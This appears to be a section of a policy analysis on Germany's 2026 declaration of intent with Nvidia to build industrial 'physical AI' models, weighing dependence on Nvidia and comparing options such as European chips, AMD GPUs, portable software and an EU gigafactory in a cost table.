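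### The declaration of intent with Nvidia

While the digital minister was preparing to announce chips from Dresden, the economy and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia on 19 October 2026 to develop models for "physical AI", which controls robots, machines and cars. The aim was to bring industrial AI into widespread use and to build "a state-of-the-art industrial AI ecosystem in Europe", according to Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*.

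The government plans to base specialised, open models for industry on Nvidia's Nemotron and Cosmos models (EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026)). Nemotron is a family of language models, and Cosmos models predict how objects behave in the physical world. German companies would contribute industrial data and engineering knowledge, and Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of businesses, researchers and officials, would involve smaller firms. Around a dozen companies were expected to take part, including Siemens, Audi and the AI company Black Forest Labs, according to deutschland.de's *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026).

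The public announcements included no budget or timetable. Four days earlier, Handelsblatt had reported on a proposal for the German government to spend hundreds of millions of euros, partly on computing and model training in Telekom's cloud (EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026)). If the government spent 200 million euros at 4 euros per GPU-hour, it could rent about 5,700 GPUs for a year and would become the anchor customer that Höttges has been asking for. Most of that computing would still run on Nvidia's machines.

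German companies would gain useful technology quickly. Siemens is testing AI applications linked to Nvidia at its Erlangen factory, and estimates that simulations could cut the engineering work needed to prepare a new circuit board for production by up to 85 per cent. Nvidia also plans to invest in four German start-ups: Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace. These investments are part of a commitment of nearly 10 billion dollars across Europe, but Nvidia did not disclose how much it would invest in each of the four.

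Nvidia would gain customers for its GPUs and access to manufacturers, who know more about factories than it does. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* that Chancellor Merz asked mid-sized companies to "open your doors for AI to make use of your data". Early reports suggested that the companies would keep control of their data. That would protect their secrets, but Nvidia could still learn which models and tools manufacturers need. Nvidia would also be a shareholder in Agile Robots, which it supplies with chips.

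Companies can download Nemotron and Cosmos, adapt them and keep the result, so the plan reduces their reliance on models available only through a US provider. But Nvidia designs the models to work best with its own chips and training tools, and German engineers would learn those tools first. Without conditions, the declaration would therefore probably deepen dependence on Nvidia's chips and software.

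The experts the Science Media Center asked before the announcement supported cooperation on similar terms. Ommer called it a necessary bridge that must not become the final destination, and wanted Germany to develop other hardware suppliers at the same time. Glauner warned against confusing the partnership with technological sovereignty and thought hundreds of millions of euros was far too little. He also said that European companies needed capital and better business conditions, and that computing capacity was not the main problem.

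The government can still add conditions, because declarations of intent are not normally legally binding and the detailed contracts would come later. The most useful condition would be to pay for a model only after its developers show that it also runs well on another company's chips. That would cost little and make the partnership fit Ommer's description of a bridge.

### The options compared

The costs in the table are rough, and several come from the calculations above.

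| Option | Dependence it reduces | What remains | Cost | Readiness | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparxity chips | Nvidia, for some tasks | Probably American or Taiwanese factories | Not announced | Announced, without a date | Telekom installs a few for show |
| Other European chips | Nvidia, mainly for running models | TSMC, US export rules | Tens of millions of euros per design, often more | Small numbers; Titania planned for 2028 | Too little money or too few orders |
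| AMD GPUs | Nvidia's prices and delivery decisions | US government, TSMC | About €25 million for 500 GPUs | Available now | Customers don't rent them |
| Portable software | CUDA | Whichever chips the customer uses | About €23,000 for a month's test, plus engineers' time | Available now for common AI tools | Nobody maintains the second version |
| Soofi | Foreign model providers | Nvidia, for training | About €20 million in federal funding | Still training in November 2026 | The model is too weak |
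| Advanced chip factory | TSMC and, with a European design, Nvidia | American tools, Asian memory | Probably tens of billions of euros | Many years away | No customers, as in Magdeburg |
| EU gigafactory | US cloud providers | Nvidia, unless the tender requires other chips | About €5 billion for GPUs | Telekom undecided in November 2026 | Reserved capacity stays empty |
| Declaration with Nvidia | US model providers | Nvidia, probably more than before | No budget announced | Signed in October 2026 | Models work well only on Nvidia's chips |
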